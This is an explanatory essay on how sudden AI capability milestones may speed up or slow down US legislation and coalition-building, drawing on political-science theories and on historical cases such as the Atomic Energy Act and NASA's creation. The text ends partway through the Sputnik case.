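# How sudden AI capability advances affect the speed of legislation and the formation of political coalitions

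## What counts as a sudden AI advance, and how can the speed of lawmaking be measured?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing, programming or recognising a face. Since 2022 the best-known systems have been large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. As these models have improved, governments have had to decide whether and how to respond. Some have passed laws, some have asked companies for promises, and some have tried to help their own companies develop AI faster. Groups and politicians have also formed coalitions, working for the same policy whether or not they share the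 same reasons.

A capability advance is a marked rise in what AI systems can do, whether or not the public notices it. It becomes a milestone when a release, demonstration, test result or published warning makes it visible, which can happen long afterwards. For example, the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT free on the web on 30 November 2022. The underlying model had finished training early that year, and programmers had been able to use its forerunner, GPT-3, since 2020. The milestone came when ChatGPT gave the public a simple way to use a capability that mostly already existed.

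### Five kinds of trigger

A public product release such as ChatGPT's lets millions of people, including legislators, judge a system for themselves. A test result reaches far fewer people. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved about three quarters of the puzzles on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test on which an OpenAI model from earlier that year had solved about 5%. Researchers discussed the result widely, but few people outside the field heard of it.

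Sometimes a developer raises the alarm about its own model. OpenAI did so in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Anthropic's 2026 warning about Claude Mythos was a bigger political event. Such warnings carry authority because developers know their own systems best, but they also raise the suspicion that the developer is advertising. An advance by a rival country works differently because it invites a comparison of national strength, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model did among American politicians in January 2025.

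The last kind is an incident, in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted limits. An incident can happen without any capability advance. When an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the problem was the system's poor performance. One event can belong to several kinds. DeepSeek's R1, for example, was a free product, had striking test scores, and was a Chinese advance. An analyst therefore has to record every kind that applies and then check which one politicians talked about.

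For measuring the speed of lawmaking, an AI advance can count as sudden if people notice it suddenly, even if the technology improves smoothly. If the length of task that a model can finish doubles every six months, an official who cares about one job that takes a person four hours will see models fail at it for years and then succeed within two or three doublings. Test scores also stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply if the questions are of similar difficulty. Political attention is uneven too. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* notes that congressional committees receive far more bills than they can pursue. Most subjects therefore get no time until something pushes them up the list.

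### What a government can do, and how easily it comes undone

Governments have quick instruments that bind hardly anyone and slow ones that bind nearly everyone. The times below are rough, and emergencies break them.

| Form of action | Usual time | What it can compel | How it comes undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement or voluntary pledge | Hours to weeks | Nothing by itself | The speaker or the company drops it |
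| Agency guidance | Weeks to months | Nothing new; it explains how the agency reads existing law | The agency withdraws or rewrites it |
| Executive order | Days to months | Federal agencies, and private firms only where existing law gives the president power over them | A president revokes it, or a court blocks it |
| State law | Months, while the legislature sits | People and firms active in that state | Repeal, a court ruling or a federal override |
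| Federal statute | Months to years | Anyone under US jurisdiction, within the Constitution | A new statute or a court ruling |

An executive order can impose duties on companies, but it has to rely on existing law and a later president can revoke it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report to the government under the Defense Production Act of 1950. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. Governors can also issue executive orders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2023 order in which Gavin Newsom, California's governor, told state agencies to review their existing powers.

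Applying an existing law can be faster than passing a new one. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that used an AI imitation of Biden's voice. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, ruled that a 1991 statute on telemarketing already covered such voices. The ruling was binding without any action by Congress, so a count of new statutes leaves out cases like this one.

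Federal law can preempt state law, which means that it overrides state laws on the same subject. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, Congress can set a minimum standard and let stricter state laws stand, as it did for medical privacy, or it can limit what states may regulate, as it did in 1978 when it barred them from regulating airline fares and routes. A president usually cannot preempt state law by order unless a statute or a constitutional power supports the order. A preemptive statute could pass very quickly after an AI milestone and leave AI companies with fewer binding rules than before, so the strictness of laws needs to be recorded separately from the speed of their passage.

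### The path of a US bill

Passing a federal statute is slow because many people or bodies can stop it, each at a stage called a veto point. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which the chamber then sends to a committee. The committee's chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing, where witnesses speak, and a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A chair who dislikes a bill or has other priorities can leave it in committee.

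In the House of Representatives, the majority party's leaders then choose which bills reach the floor. Most of those bills go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For more contested bills, the leaders ask the Rules Committee, where their party holds nine of the thirteen seats, to set the terms of debate.

The Senate has no such shortcut. One senator's objection, or the threat of one (a "hold"), can stop the chamber from taking up a bill by unanimous consent. Senators can also filibuster, which means keeping debate open indefinitely. Ending a filibuster requires a cloture motion signed by 16 senators, a wait of two days of session, and usually the votes of 60 of the 100 members. Up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Legislative Process on the Senate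 Floor*. A minority can force this process twice, first on taking up the bill and then on passing it. The main way around it is budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but is meant for taxes and spending.

Both chambers must then agree on identical text, and the president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Presidents sent back 454 bills between 1947 and 2022, and Congress overrode 50 of those vetoes, according to Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024).

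Some of these barriers stop more bills than others. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) tracks the more than 700 bills that the House sent to the Senate in each Congress (the two-year term between elections) from 2017 onwards. Between 56% and 61% of them got no action in the Senate, and only 2% to 5% reached the floor and failed there. The filibuster matters more than the second figure suggests, because leaders rarely spend floor time on a bill that they expect to lose. Still, bills usually fail without any Senate action, so researchers have no vote to study.

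### A clock with four readings

Speed is measured as the number of days from the date a trigger becomes public to each of four events. The first hearing is the first legislative committee session mainly about the capability or harm in question. The first bill is the first one whose text or sponsor links it to the trigger. The first executive action is an order, a directive or a formal agency decision, but not a speech. The first binding statute is dated from its signature, because many laws take effect months or years later. If an event has not happened, it should be recorded as "none after so many days", because leaving such cases out would make governments look faster than they are.

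The four measures track attention, proposals, executive power and law, and they can give very different results. The first bill is the weakest measure. Members of Congress introduced 15,234 bills and joint resolutions in 2021–22, about 21 a day, so someone will introduce a bill soon after almost any event.

Measuring speed by bill number is also misleading. The $2.2 trillion pandemic relief act of March 2020 passed Congress in little more than a week, but it carried the number of a January 2019 health-tax bill whose text the Senate had replaced. Counting from that bill's introduction gives 428 days. Measurement therefore has to start from the trigger and follow the proposal's text, even if the bill number changes.

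### How often bills pass, and how long they take

Of those 15,234 measures from 2021–22, 362 became public laws, a rate of 2.4%. The same calculation on Brookings' figures gives 8.4% for 1947–48. Congress now passes fewer laws, but the average statute grew over that period from two and a half pages to 24. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016) reports that 2,513 of nearly 70,000 bills from 2001 to 2015 were enacted, or 3.6%. State legislatures enact a far larger share of their bills, above 30% according to *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018).

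The most recent figures are lower still. In early November 2026, *US Congress Legislature*, from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, showed that the Congress that began in January 2025 had completed 140 of 19,835 measures, compared with 275 of 19,315 in the whole previous Congress. LegiScan also counts resolutions that can never become law, which pushes its rate below Brookings'. The 140 will probably rise, because Congress works to deadlines. It passed 44% of the laws of 2019–20 in the last two months of the term, according to Pew Research Center's *Nothing lame about this lame duck*. Nearly a third of that Congress's laws were ceremonial, such as those naming post offices.

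A raw pass rate also leaves out proposals that become law as part of a larger bill, such as the annual defence bill. Volden and Wiseman searched for matching text and found that in 2021–22, 12% of House-passed bills became law this way, up from 7% four years earlier, and another 28% became law under their own names. A search for AI laws by title would miss the proposals enacted within larger bills.

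The evidence on duration is thinner, and there does not seem to be an accepted average for federal statutes. The best study is Hughes and Carlson's *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process* (2015). It covers important bills from 1949 to 2010, defined as the top quarter by coverage in the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress. It estimates the chance that a pending bill will pass on any given day, so bills that failed are counted too. *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower* (Hughes and Carlson, 2015) reports that important bills took about 60 days longer when different parties held the presidency and at least one chamber. The delay appeared only when the parties were fairly far apart ideologically. Hughes and Carlson also cite the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which took 187 days from introduction to signature even though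 one party controlled the presidency and both chambers. Months of debate had already taken place before the bill existed.

For a state comparison, Plural's *Bill Passage Timelines in California*, a software company's analysis of its own data, found that bills took an average of 32 to 33 weeks from introduction to the passage vote between 2007 and 2022. Individual bills took from one week to nearly a hundred. So roughly half a year to a year is an ordinary pace for a successful bill, and anything under two months is fast. Congress can move that fast. In March 2020, it passed a paid sick leave and testing law on the 18th and a large relief act nine days later. The Government Affairs Institute's *Congress in Crisis is Congress at Work* contrasts these laws with how little of substance Congress had produced earlier in the term.

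### Why a short interval proves little

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, so the 610 days between that release and the Act's entry into force understate how long the law took. *The Legislative Recycling Bin* shows that a substantial share of the bills in any U.S. Congress have appeared in an earlier one or will return in a later one. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025), which traced reused text from 2003 to 2023, finds that public and media attention influences which failed bills members bring back. A bill that appears three weeks after an AI milestone may therefore be an old one that members revived because of the milestone, in which case the milestone contributed to its appearance, but less than the dates suggest.

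Biden's order came 334 days after ChatGPT's release. In between, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training, and leading companies made safety pledges at the White House. The dates alone cannot show how much each of these events contributed to the order.

The problem gets worse as milestones become more frequent. If they arrive at random, one a month on average, about 63% of days fall within a month of the latest milestone, and 86% within two months. A law that Congress passed for unrelated reasons would look like a prompt response most of the time. The end-of-term rush creates another false pattern, because any milestone in the autumn of an election year will precede a burst of lawmaking. People also remember the advances that laws followed and forget the others, which is a good reason to list the milestones before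 looking at what governments did.

Comparing drafts of the law gives better evidence. The Commission's 2021 text had no rules for general-purpose models, while the final AI Act has a chapter on them. This suggests that ChatGPT affected the law's content, but national governments had been drafting language on such models since late 2021, so the release furthered work that had already begun.

Comparison groups also help. Suppose the share of AI bills that get a hearing rises from 5% to 12% after a milestone, while the share for similar bills on data privacy rises from 5% to 9%. A general surge of interest in technology could account for four of the seven points, leaving three for the milestone. Differences in state calendars come closer to an experiment. The Texas legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so a milestone can occur when some legislatures are in session and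 others are not, for reasons unrelated to AI. Forecasts could also help. The 2016 enactment model estimates a bill's chances from its text and from facts such as whether the sponsor belongs to the majority party. If an AI bill repeatedly did better than its forecast after a milestone, the difference would be worth explaining.

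## How could a visible AI advance speed up lawmaking, or slow it down?

Comparing AI bills with similar bills can suggest that a milestone made a difference, but explaining how requires a theory of why governments act on some problems and leave others alone for decades. Political scientists have developed several such theories, mainly by studying subjects such as health care, oil spills, pensions and water policy. Applying them to AI assumes that legislators treat it much as they treat other subjects.

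### Three streams and a short window

The best-known theory comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the American political scientist John Kingdon, who drew on more than 240 interviews with people working on federal policy, mostly in health and transport. Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently of one another. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem that government should solve, perhaps because a statistic gets worse or an accident happens. In the policy stream, specialists such as researchers and congressional staff develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, lobbying and the public mood.

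A policy window is a brief chance to join problems, policies and politics. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that this usually takes a policy entrepreneur, someone who spends a lot of time, energy and money promoting a change. The entrepreneur must persuade officials that a favoured proposal solves the problem they have just noticed.

A proposal often exists before the problem becomes urgent. Kingdon compares the specialists' world to the "primeval soup" in which life began, where ideas float around, combine and mostly disappear (reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*). Specialists spend years "softening up" their colleagues with papers, speeches, hearings and bills that have little chance of passing, so a bill that dies in committee can be useful preparation for a later one. Kingdon writes that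 policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait" with their solutions (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). They do so because it is too late to start working out a solution once attention has suddenly shifted to a problem, according to Cairney (2017) in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*.

Suppose a company demonstrates that its new model can break into banks' computer systems. The demonstration changes the problem stream, the set of problems lawmakers are paying attention to. By itself, it doesn't produce a workable bill or persuade a committee chair who thinks banks should look after their own security. If a bill on testing such models already exists and the chair's party sees an advantage in it, the demonstration may be enough to move the bill forward, but otherwise the likely result is a hearing.

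Kingdon wrote about how subjects reach the agenda, not how they become law. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later work that divides the process into two stages. In one version, a problem and a proposal first meet in an "agenda window", and the proposal then needs a "decision window", in which party numbers and veto points matter most. In another, the first window yields only a commitment to act, which politicians then have to bargain into a law. Under either version, an AI milestone could open the first window but not the second, producing many hearings and bills but no statute.

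The theory is popular partly because it is flexible, but this flexibility is also its main weakness. DeLeo and his co-authors found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use the same words with different meanings. After any law passes, an analyst can say that the streams must have met. A fair test would identify the available bills, their sponsors and the political obstacles before the milestone, and predict which bills would progress.

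### Why some disasters lead to laws

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examines focusing events, which can change the problem stream overnight. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to greater harm in future, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. An industry that usually hears of a problem first therefore has no chance to prepare its own account. Birkland studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups then tried either to widen the discussion or to contain it.

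How the hearings went depended on who was already organised. After big earthquakes, the witnesses were mostly scientists, engineers and officials, who broadly agreed on what to do. The discussion stayed technical because earthquakes have no lobby in their favour and few members of the public campaign against them.

Oil spills have visible victims and an obvious culprit. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, environmental groups were ready to press for stricter rules, and pictures of oil-covered birds and otters helped them. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, but the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, just under seventeen months after the spill.

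Nuclear accidents produced more of a stand-off. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 frightened people, but the plant released little radiation. The industry and its critics already had strong organisations, and much of their argument was about what the accident meant. Critics took it as proof that nuclear power was dangerous, while supporters could point out that the containment building had worked.

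Signé draws three conditions from Birkland's work: whether the public already cares about the subject, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act. By these conditions, most AI milestones look more like Three Mile Island than the *Exxon Valdez*. A demonstration of a dangerous capability reveals a possible harm, but experts can disagree about how likely it is, and there is little to photograph. A popular new product may not look harmful. An incident with identifiable victims fits Birkland's definition much better, even if the system involved is not very capable.

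### Long stability, then a burst

Kingdon's theory is about what makes change possible. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones also wanted to explain why most policies hardly change for years even though problems and proposals keep arriving. In their 1993 theory, punctuated equilibrium, a small group of officials and interest groups often has a "policy monopoly", controlling both how people understand an issue and which institution decides it. The monopoly breaks down when outsiders spread a different understanding or take the issue to another institution. Each newcomer then attracts others, and policy can change a great deal in a short time.

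Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, add an explanation based on friction. In its simplest form, a government's response is R = βS − C, where S is the strength of the signal that something needs attention, β is the benefit of acting on it, and C is the cost of reaching a decision. While βS is smaller than C, nothing happens. The equation explains the long quiet periods but not the bursts, since a signal just above the threshold would bring only a small response. To explain the bursts, they compare politics to an earthquake, in which friction holds the plates still while pressure builds. Breaking a deadlock also takes so much organised effort that the resulting change tends to be large.

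The main example is Social Security, the American public pension system. Between 1939 and 1950, two presidents asked for reform, committees held hearings, and members of Congress introduced many bills, 54 in 1941 alone, but Congress passed only two very minor changes. Then in August 1950, a single law raised pensions by 77% and greatly increased the number of people covered.

To see whether this pattern is general, Jones and colleagues collected 305,486 observations of change in American politics and the stock market. They measured how uneven the changes were with a statistic called kurtosis:

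k = [Σ(x − μ)⁴ / n] ÷ [Σ(x − μ)² / n]²

Here x is a single change, μ is the average change and n is the number of changes. The fourth power gives rare, very large changes a lot of weight. A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. As an invented example, a budget that stayed the same in 98 years out of 100, rose by 50% in one year and fell by 50% in another would have a kurtosis of 50. These are some of the real figures from Jones and colleagues:

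| What changed | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Vote swings in House elections | 3.67 |
| Daily stock market returns | 7.63 |
| Number of executive orders on a topic | 9.75 |
| Number of *New York Times* stories on a topic | 10.18 |
| Number of federal statutes on a topic | 23.81 |
| Number of Senate hearings on a topic | 28.42 |
| Number of House hearings on a topic | 29.28 |
| Federal budget authority (permission to spend) | 85.29 |

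Executive orders, which need only one person's decision, come in a more even flow than statutes, and budgets are the most uneven of all. This broadly supports the idea that friction produces bursts, but hearings don't fit the pattern. Holding a hearing is much easier than passing a law, so hearings should have a lower kurtosis than statutes, yet theirs is higher. Kurtosis is also so sensitive to extreme values that the researchers left out changes of more than 1,000%.

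A more basic objection is that wars, recessions and disasters may arrive in bursts, in which case even a government without friction would act in bursts. Comparing institutions helps answer this, because they all face roughly the same world. Baumgartner and several colleagues (2009) later found that, in each country they studied, institutions where decisions were harder to reach had higher kurtosis. *A general empirical law of public budgets* found mostly small budget changes with occasional large ones in many Western democracies, both parliamentary and presidential. In *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, Epp and Baumgartner tested whether the pattern comes from how researchers handle the American data, and their corrections made only small differences.

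None of this can predict when a burst of legislation will come. A run of AI milestones without a federal statute is therefore weak evidence that Congress will never pass one, although the same run would also occur if Congress never did.

### Allies by belief and allies by profit

Once AI is on the agenda, somebody has to assemble enough votes to pass a law. *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988), by the political scientist Paul Sabatier, sets out a theory of how people with different jobs come to work together on policy over a decade or more. Sabatier and Christopher Weible revised the theory in *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007). In this account, most policy comes from specialists in a "subsystem", such as California water policy. They include legislators, officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists, and they form an advocacy coalition if they share important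 beliefs and coordinate their work to some degree. A subsystem usually has two to five coalitions.

Sabatier divides beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general, such as how far a person trusts markets or governments, and people mostly acquire them in childhood. Policy core beliefs apply to a whole policy area, such as how serious its problems are and who should solve them. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the budget of a single programme. New evidence can change secondary beliefs, but it rarely changes the other two kinds. After an AI milestone, a believer in free markets might therefore accept that one test is inadequate without accepting that government should license AI models.

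Conflict also strengthens coalitions. People feel losses more than gains and remember defeats better than victories, so they see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. Sabatier calls this the "devil shift". It encourages allies to stick together and makes compromise with the other side harder.

The evidence that shared beliefs create coalitions is decent but mixed. Weible asked people involved in California's marine protected areas which organisations they tried to coordinate with, and found that they grouped by policy core belief. However, Daniel Nohrstedt found that politicians gave up some of their policy core beliefs for party unity and votes. Research on offshore oil leasing found that self-interest mattered more to business groups than to groups with an ideological purpose.

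Sabatier originally argued that major policy change needs a shock from outside the policy subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government. The shock can lead to such change only if it gives one coalition new resources or allies, or makes the dominant coalition doubt its own position. The 2007 version of his theory adds other routes, including a disaster inside the subsystem and a negotiated agreement. An AI milestone could be an internal shock for people who work on AI policy and an external one for people who work on banking or school policy, whom it may bring into AI politics for the first time.

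*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes a different kind of alliance, whose members don't need to share beliefs or even be in contact. The title refers to two groups that supported American laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors. In Yandle's view, companies often want regulation because it protects them from competition and technological change.

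Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), went further and argued that lasting social regulation needs both moral campaigners and firms that stand to gain. The campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the firms provide money and political help. Firms care especially about the details of a law. Bootleggers, for example, wanted a ban on Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking would have ruined them. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because western producers lost the advantage of a cleaner product.

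The word "coalition" here covers both Sabatier's groups and Yandle's. The difference affects how long they last, since a firm that supports a rule for profit will leave when the rule stops being profitable. Yandle's idea is easy to overuse. Almost any rule benefits some company, and Yandle remarks that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere" once a person knows the theory. But a company's profit from a rule doesn't show that it caused the rule. Lobbying or amendments aimed at the clauses that hurt its competitors would be better evidence. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) adds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly between administrations, so a firm may need different partners after an election.

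### How a milestone could speed things up

Attention is the easiest thing for a milestone to change, and it may move an AI bill ahead of others in a crowded committee. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media led attention in Congress when people discussed AI's economic effects, but not when they discussed its ethics. If that still holds, a milestone that makes people worry about jobs should produce more hearings than one that makes them worry about fairness.

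Officials may also revise their estimate of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will soon be able to disable a power grid. The senator then sees a laboratory demonstration that would be eight times as likely if the danger were real. The senator's odds should rise from 1:9 to 8:9, or a probability of about 47%. Real officials are less systematic. Jones and colleagues argue that decision makers follow a few indicators and update them only occasionally. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) call this pattern disproportionate information processing, in which people react too little to most news and very strongly to some. A senator who has ignored years of steady progress may therefore change position after one vivid demonstration that adds little to what experts already knew.

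A bill that has already been drafted can find new sponsors quickly after an AI milestone. This follows from Kingdon's work and explains why old text may reappear a few weeks later. The sponsors save the months that drafting and early negotiation would take, but the bill may suit an older problem better than the new one. Cosponsors who join soon after the milestone and mention it in their statements are a useful sign that it brought the bill new support.

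A leading AI developer that opposed all regulation before a milestone may also change sides afterwards, because it expects some law to pass and would prefer to help write it. It may gain from the law, since safety tests that cost ten million dollars are a small expense for a very large company but could put a new one out of business. Yandle also points out that industries with national markets tend to like uniform federal rules, and a company facing many different state laws might accept a federal one if it preempted them. In any of these cases a bill could lose its best-funded opponent, but the company would probably ask for changes to the text in return.

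The White House, an agency or a state legislature can also act before Congress does. This produces a quicker response, but it could either speed up or slow down federal legislation. Companies may respond to a state law by asking Congress for a national standard, or legislators may conclude from an executive order that the problem is under control.

### How the same milestone could slow a law down

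Rapid progress makes rules hard to write. If the length of task that AI can complete doubled every six months, it would quadruple during a year of debate. A bill that regulates models above a certain size may then miss smaller models with the same abilities, or burden large ones that are no longer unusual. Legislators can rewrite the definitions, but each rewrite may reopen a compromise, and some legislators will prefer to wait for the technology to settle. Legislators can instead delegate the details to an agency, which keeps the law up to date for longer but starts a new argument over how much power the agency should have. Companies can also lose interest in regulation that protects them. Yandle gives the example of the telephone company AT&T, whose legal monopoly became less valuable when microwave, satellite and computer technology created better opportunities outside it.

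A milestone alerts opponents as well as supporters. Companies and campaigners who would lose from a bill may do little lobbying while nobody expects it to pass, but they have a reason to spend money once it looks likely to. Veto points favour them because a bill has to survive every stage, so opponents need to win only once. Because of the devil shift, each side may also read a modest bill as the first step towards something extreme. The bills that attract the most attention can therefore be the hardest to pass, while a narrow measure inside a large spending or defence bill gets through.

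Officials may also worry about falling behind a rival country. In Kingdon's terms, they attach a different problem to the same event. Testing and licensing look like solutions if the problem is that AI might cause an accident, but if the problem is that China might build better AI, the natural proposals are subsidies, faster permits for power plants, and fewer restrictions. Fear of falling behind mainly delays laws that restrict AI companies, though it can speed up laws that help them.

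Attention can also fade because another crisis replaces AI in the news or people get used to what the new model does. A weak response, such as a hearing and a voluntary pledge, may also leave officials feeling that they have dealt with the matter. For these reasons, the policy windows Kingdon describes are short, and many close before anyone uses them. Bills in Congress are especially vulnerable to this loss of attention because their supporters need to keep several groups interested, one after another.

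### An illustrative example: how long does a window last?

A simple model shows how fading attention and preparation interact. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real milestone. Suppose that attention to AI jumps to 8 times its normal level and then halves every 3 months:

A(t) = 8 × 2^(−t/3)

Suppose a bill moves forward only while attention is at least twice its normal level. If attention is 4 times normal 3 months after an AI milestone and twice normal after 6, the window for passing a bill lasts 6 months. A bill that needs 9 months of work fails, but one that is already drafted and needs only 4 months passes while attention is still about 3 times normal.

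Suppose a second shock in month 5 restores attention to its peak. The window then stays open for another 6 months, until month 11, so the 9-month bill passes with 2 months to spare.

| Month | Attention after one shock | Attention with a second shock in month 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The length of the window is the halving time multiplied by log₂(peak ÷ threshold), or 3 × log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 6 months here. Because of the logarithm, a bigger shock adds little time. Doubling the peak to 16 times normal adds only 3 months, just enough for the 9-month bill. A bill that needed a year would require a peak of 32 times normal. Finishing 5 months of drafting before the milestone would help the 9-month bill as much as more than tripling the peak.

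The timing of the second shock also matters. If it came in month 7, after the first window had closed, the slower bill would have 6 months of work behind it and could still pass in month 10 if its sponsors picked up where they had left off. If they had to start again, for instance because a different bill was needed after the new event, the second window would be too short.

In the model, attention falls below normal after month 9, which makes little sense but is easy to fix. If only the attention above normal halves every 3 months, the window lasts about 8.4 months instead of 6. The 9-month bill still fails, but so narrowly that a small change in the assumptions could reverse the result.

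The model also has more serious omissions. It leaves out a bill's opponents, although the attention that helps the bill may also mobilize them. It also omits committee chairs and Senate minorities, who can stop a popular bill, and end-of-term deadlines, which can revive a neglected one. It treats all attention as helpful, even if the public wants faster AI development rather than regulation. And it gives a second shock the same effect as the first, although people who have already seen several startling AI systems may barely notice the next.

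## Why did laws follow the atomic bomb and Sputnik within a year, but not gene splicing or Dolly the sheep?

Theories about policy windows and coalitions are easier to test on finished episodes than on AI. The American atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 and the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 each led to major US laws within a year. Gene splicing in the 1970s and Dolly, the cloned sheep that Scottish scientists announced in 1997, also caused alarm and together prompted dozens of bills, but Congress enacted none of them. The table measures time the same way for all four cases and adds a British cloning law for comparison.

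| Shock, and the date the count starts | First hearing | First bill | First executive action | First national statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 64 days | 58 days or fewer | None needed; the Army already ran the programme | 360 days |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | 52 days | About 3 months, once Congress returned | 34 days (a presidential science adviser) | 298 days (space), 333 days (education) |
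| Gene splicing, 26 July 1974 | About 9 months | About 30 months | About 10 weeks (an advisory committee), 698 days (guidelines) | None |
| Dolly, 24 February 1997 | 9 days | 3 days | Same day (an ethics review), 8 days (a funding ban) | None by 2015 |
| British court ruling on cloning, 15 November 2001 | None | 6 days | An appeal against the ruling | 19 days |

The start date for gene splicing is the day leading biologists published a call to pause some experiments. This is a judgement, since two scientists had already published a warning in September 1973. Counting from that warning would add ten months to every figure in the row.

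The speed of the first reaction was a poor guide to whether a law would follow. Of the four American shocks, Dolly brought the fastest hearing, bill and executive action, but no statute.

### The atomic bomb: both sides wanted a law

Officials began drafting an atomic energy law before most Americans knew the bomb existed. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says their draft reached President Harry Truman soon after the fighting ended. It became the May-Johnson bill, which Truman asked Congress to pass quickly on 3 October 1945. The bill would have given a commission of soldiers and civilians control over all atomic energy. People who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years, the American Physical Society notes. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project that built the bomb, testified in favour, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's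 leading scientific advisers.

The project's scientists disagreed about the bill. Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, went to Washington to lobby against it, arguing that civilians should control atomic energy and that the secrecy rules would damage scientific work. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to criticise the bill. The scientists also had unusual prestige. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes an article of the time that called them "awesome creatures".

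Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut chaired a new special committee on atomic energy, and in December 1945 he introduced a rival to the May-Johnson bill that put civilians in charge. Congress and eventually Truman rejected May-Johnson because it gave the military too much power, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb. In *Letter to Senator McMahon*, Truman called for a law "with utmost speed". Groves still objected to civilians holding the weapons.

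The final version was a compromise, with a commission of five civilians and a military committee to advise it. The Senate debated and passed it in little more than two hours on 1 June 1946, by voice vote, according to Time. The House followed on 20 July, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

Members of the winning coalition wanted different things. The scientists wanted freedom to do research and publish it, McMahon and other senators wanted the armed forces under civilian authority, and Truman wanted a working agency. They agreed on who should be in charge but disagreed about secrecy, and the scientists lost much of that argument. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which helped those who wanted tighter rules. The Act allowed the death penalty for passing atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States.

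But both sides wanted a statute. The government owned the factories, the uranium and the bombs, and the Army was running them under wartime arrangements that nobody expected to last. There was no private atomic industry to lobby against regulation. So when the first bill failed, its opponents had to write another one.

### Sputnik: an old school bill with a new name

Sputnik was a rival's achievement, and other shocks soon followed it. The Soviet Union put a dog into orbit in November 1957, and in December the rocket for the first American attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the launch pad. In the model of fading attention, events like these renew attention before the chance to legislate has passed. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings on 25 November, although Congress was not due back until January.

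Most of the new space agency already existed as the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research body founded in 1915 that had about 8,000 employees. President Dwight Eisenhower's advisers proposed making it the core of a space agency. Eisenhower sent Congress a bill in April 1958 and signed the law creating NASA on 29 July. The armed forces had their own space plans, but the law left military work with the Defense Department, so the military's supporters had less reason to oppose it.

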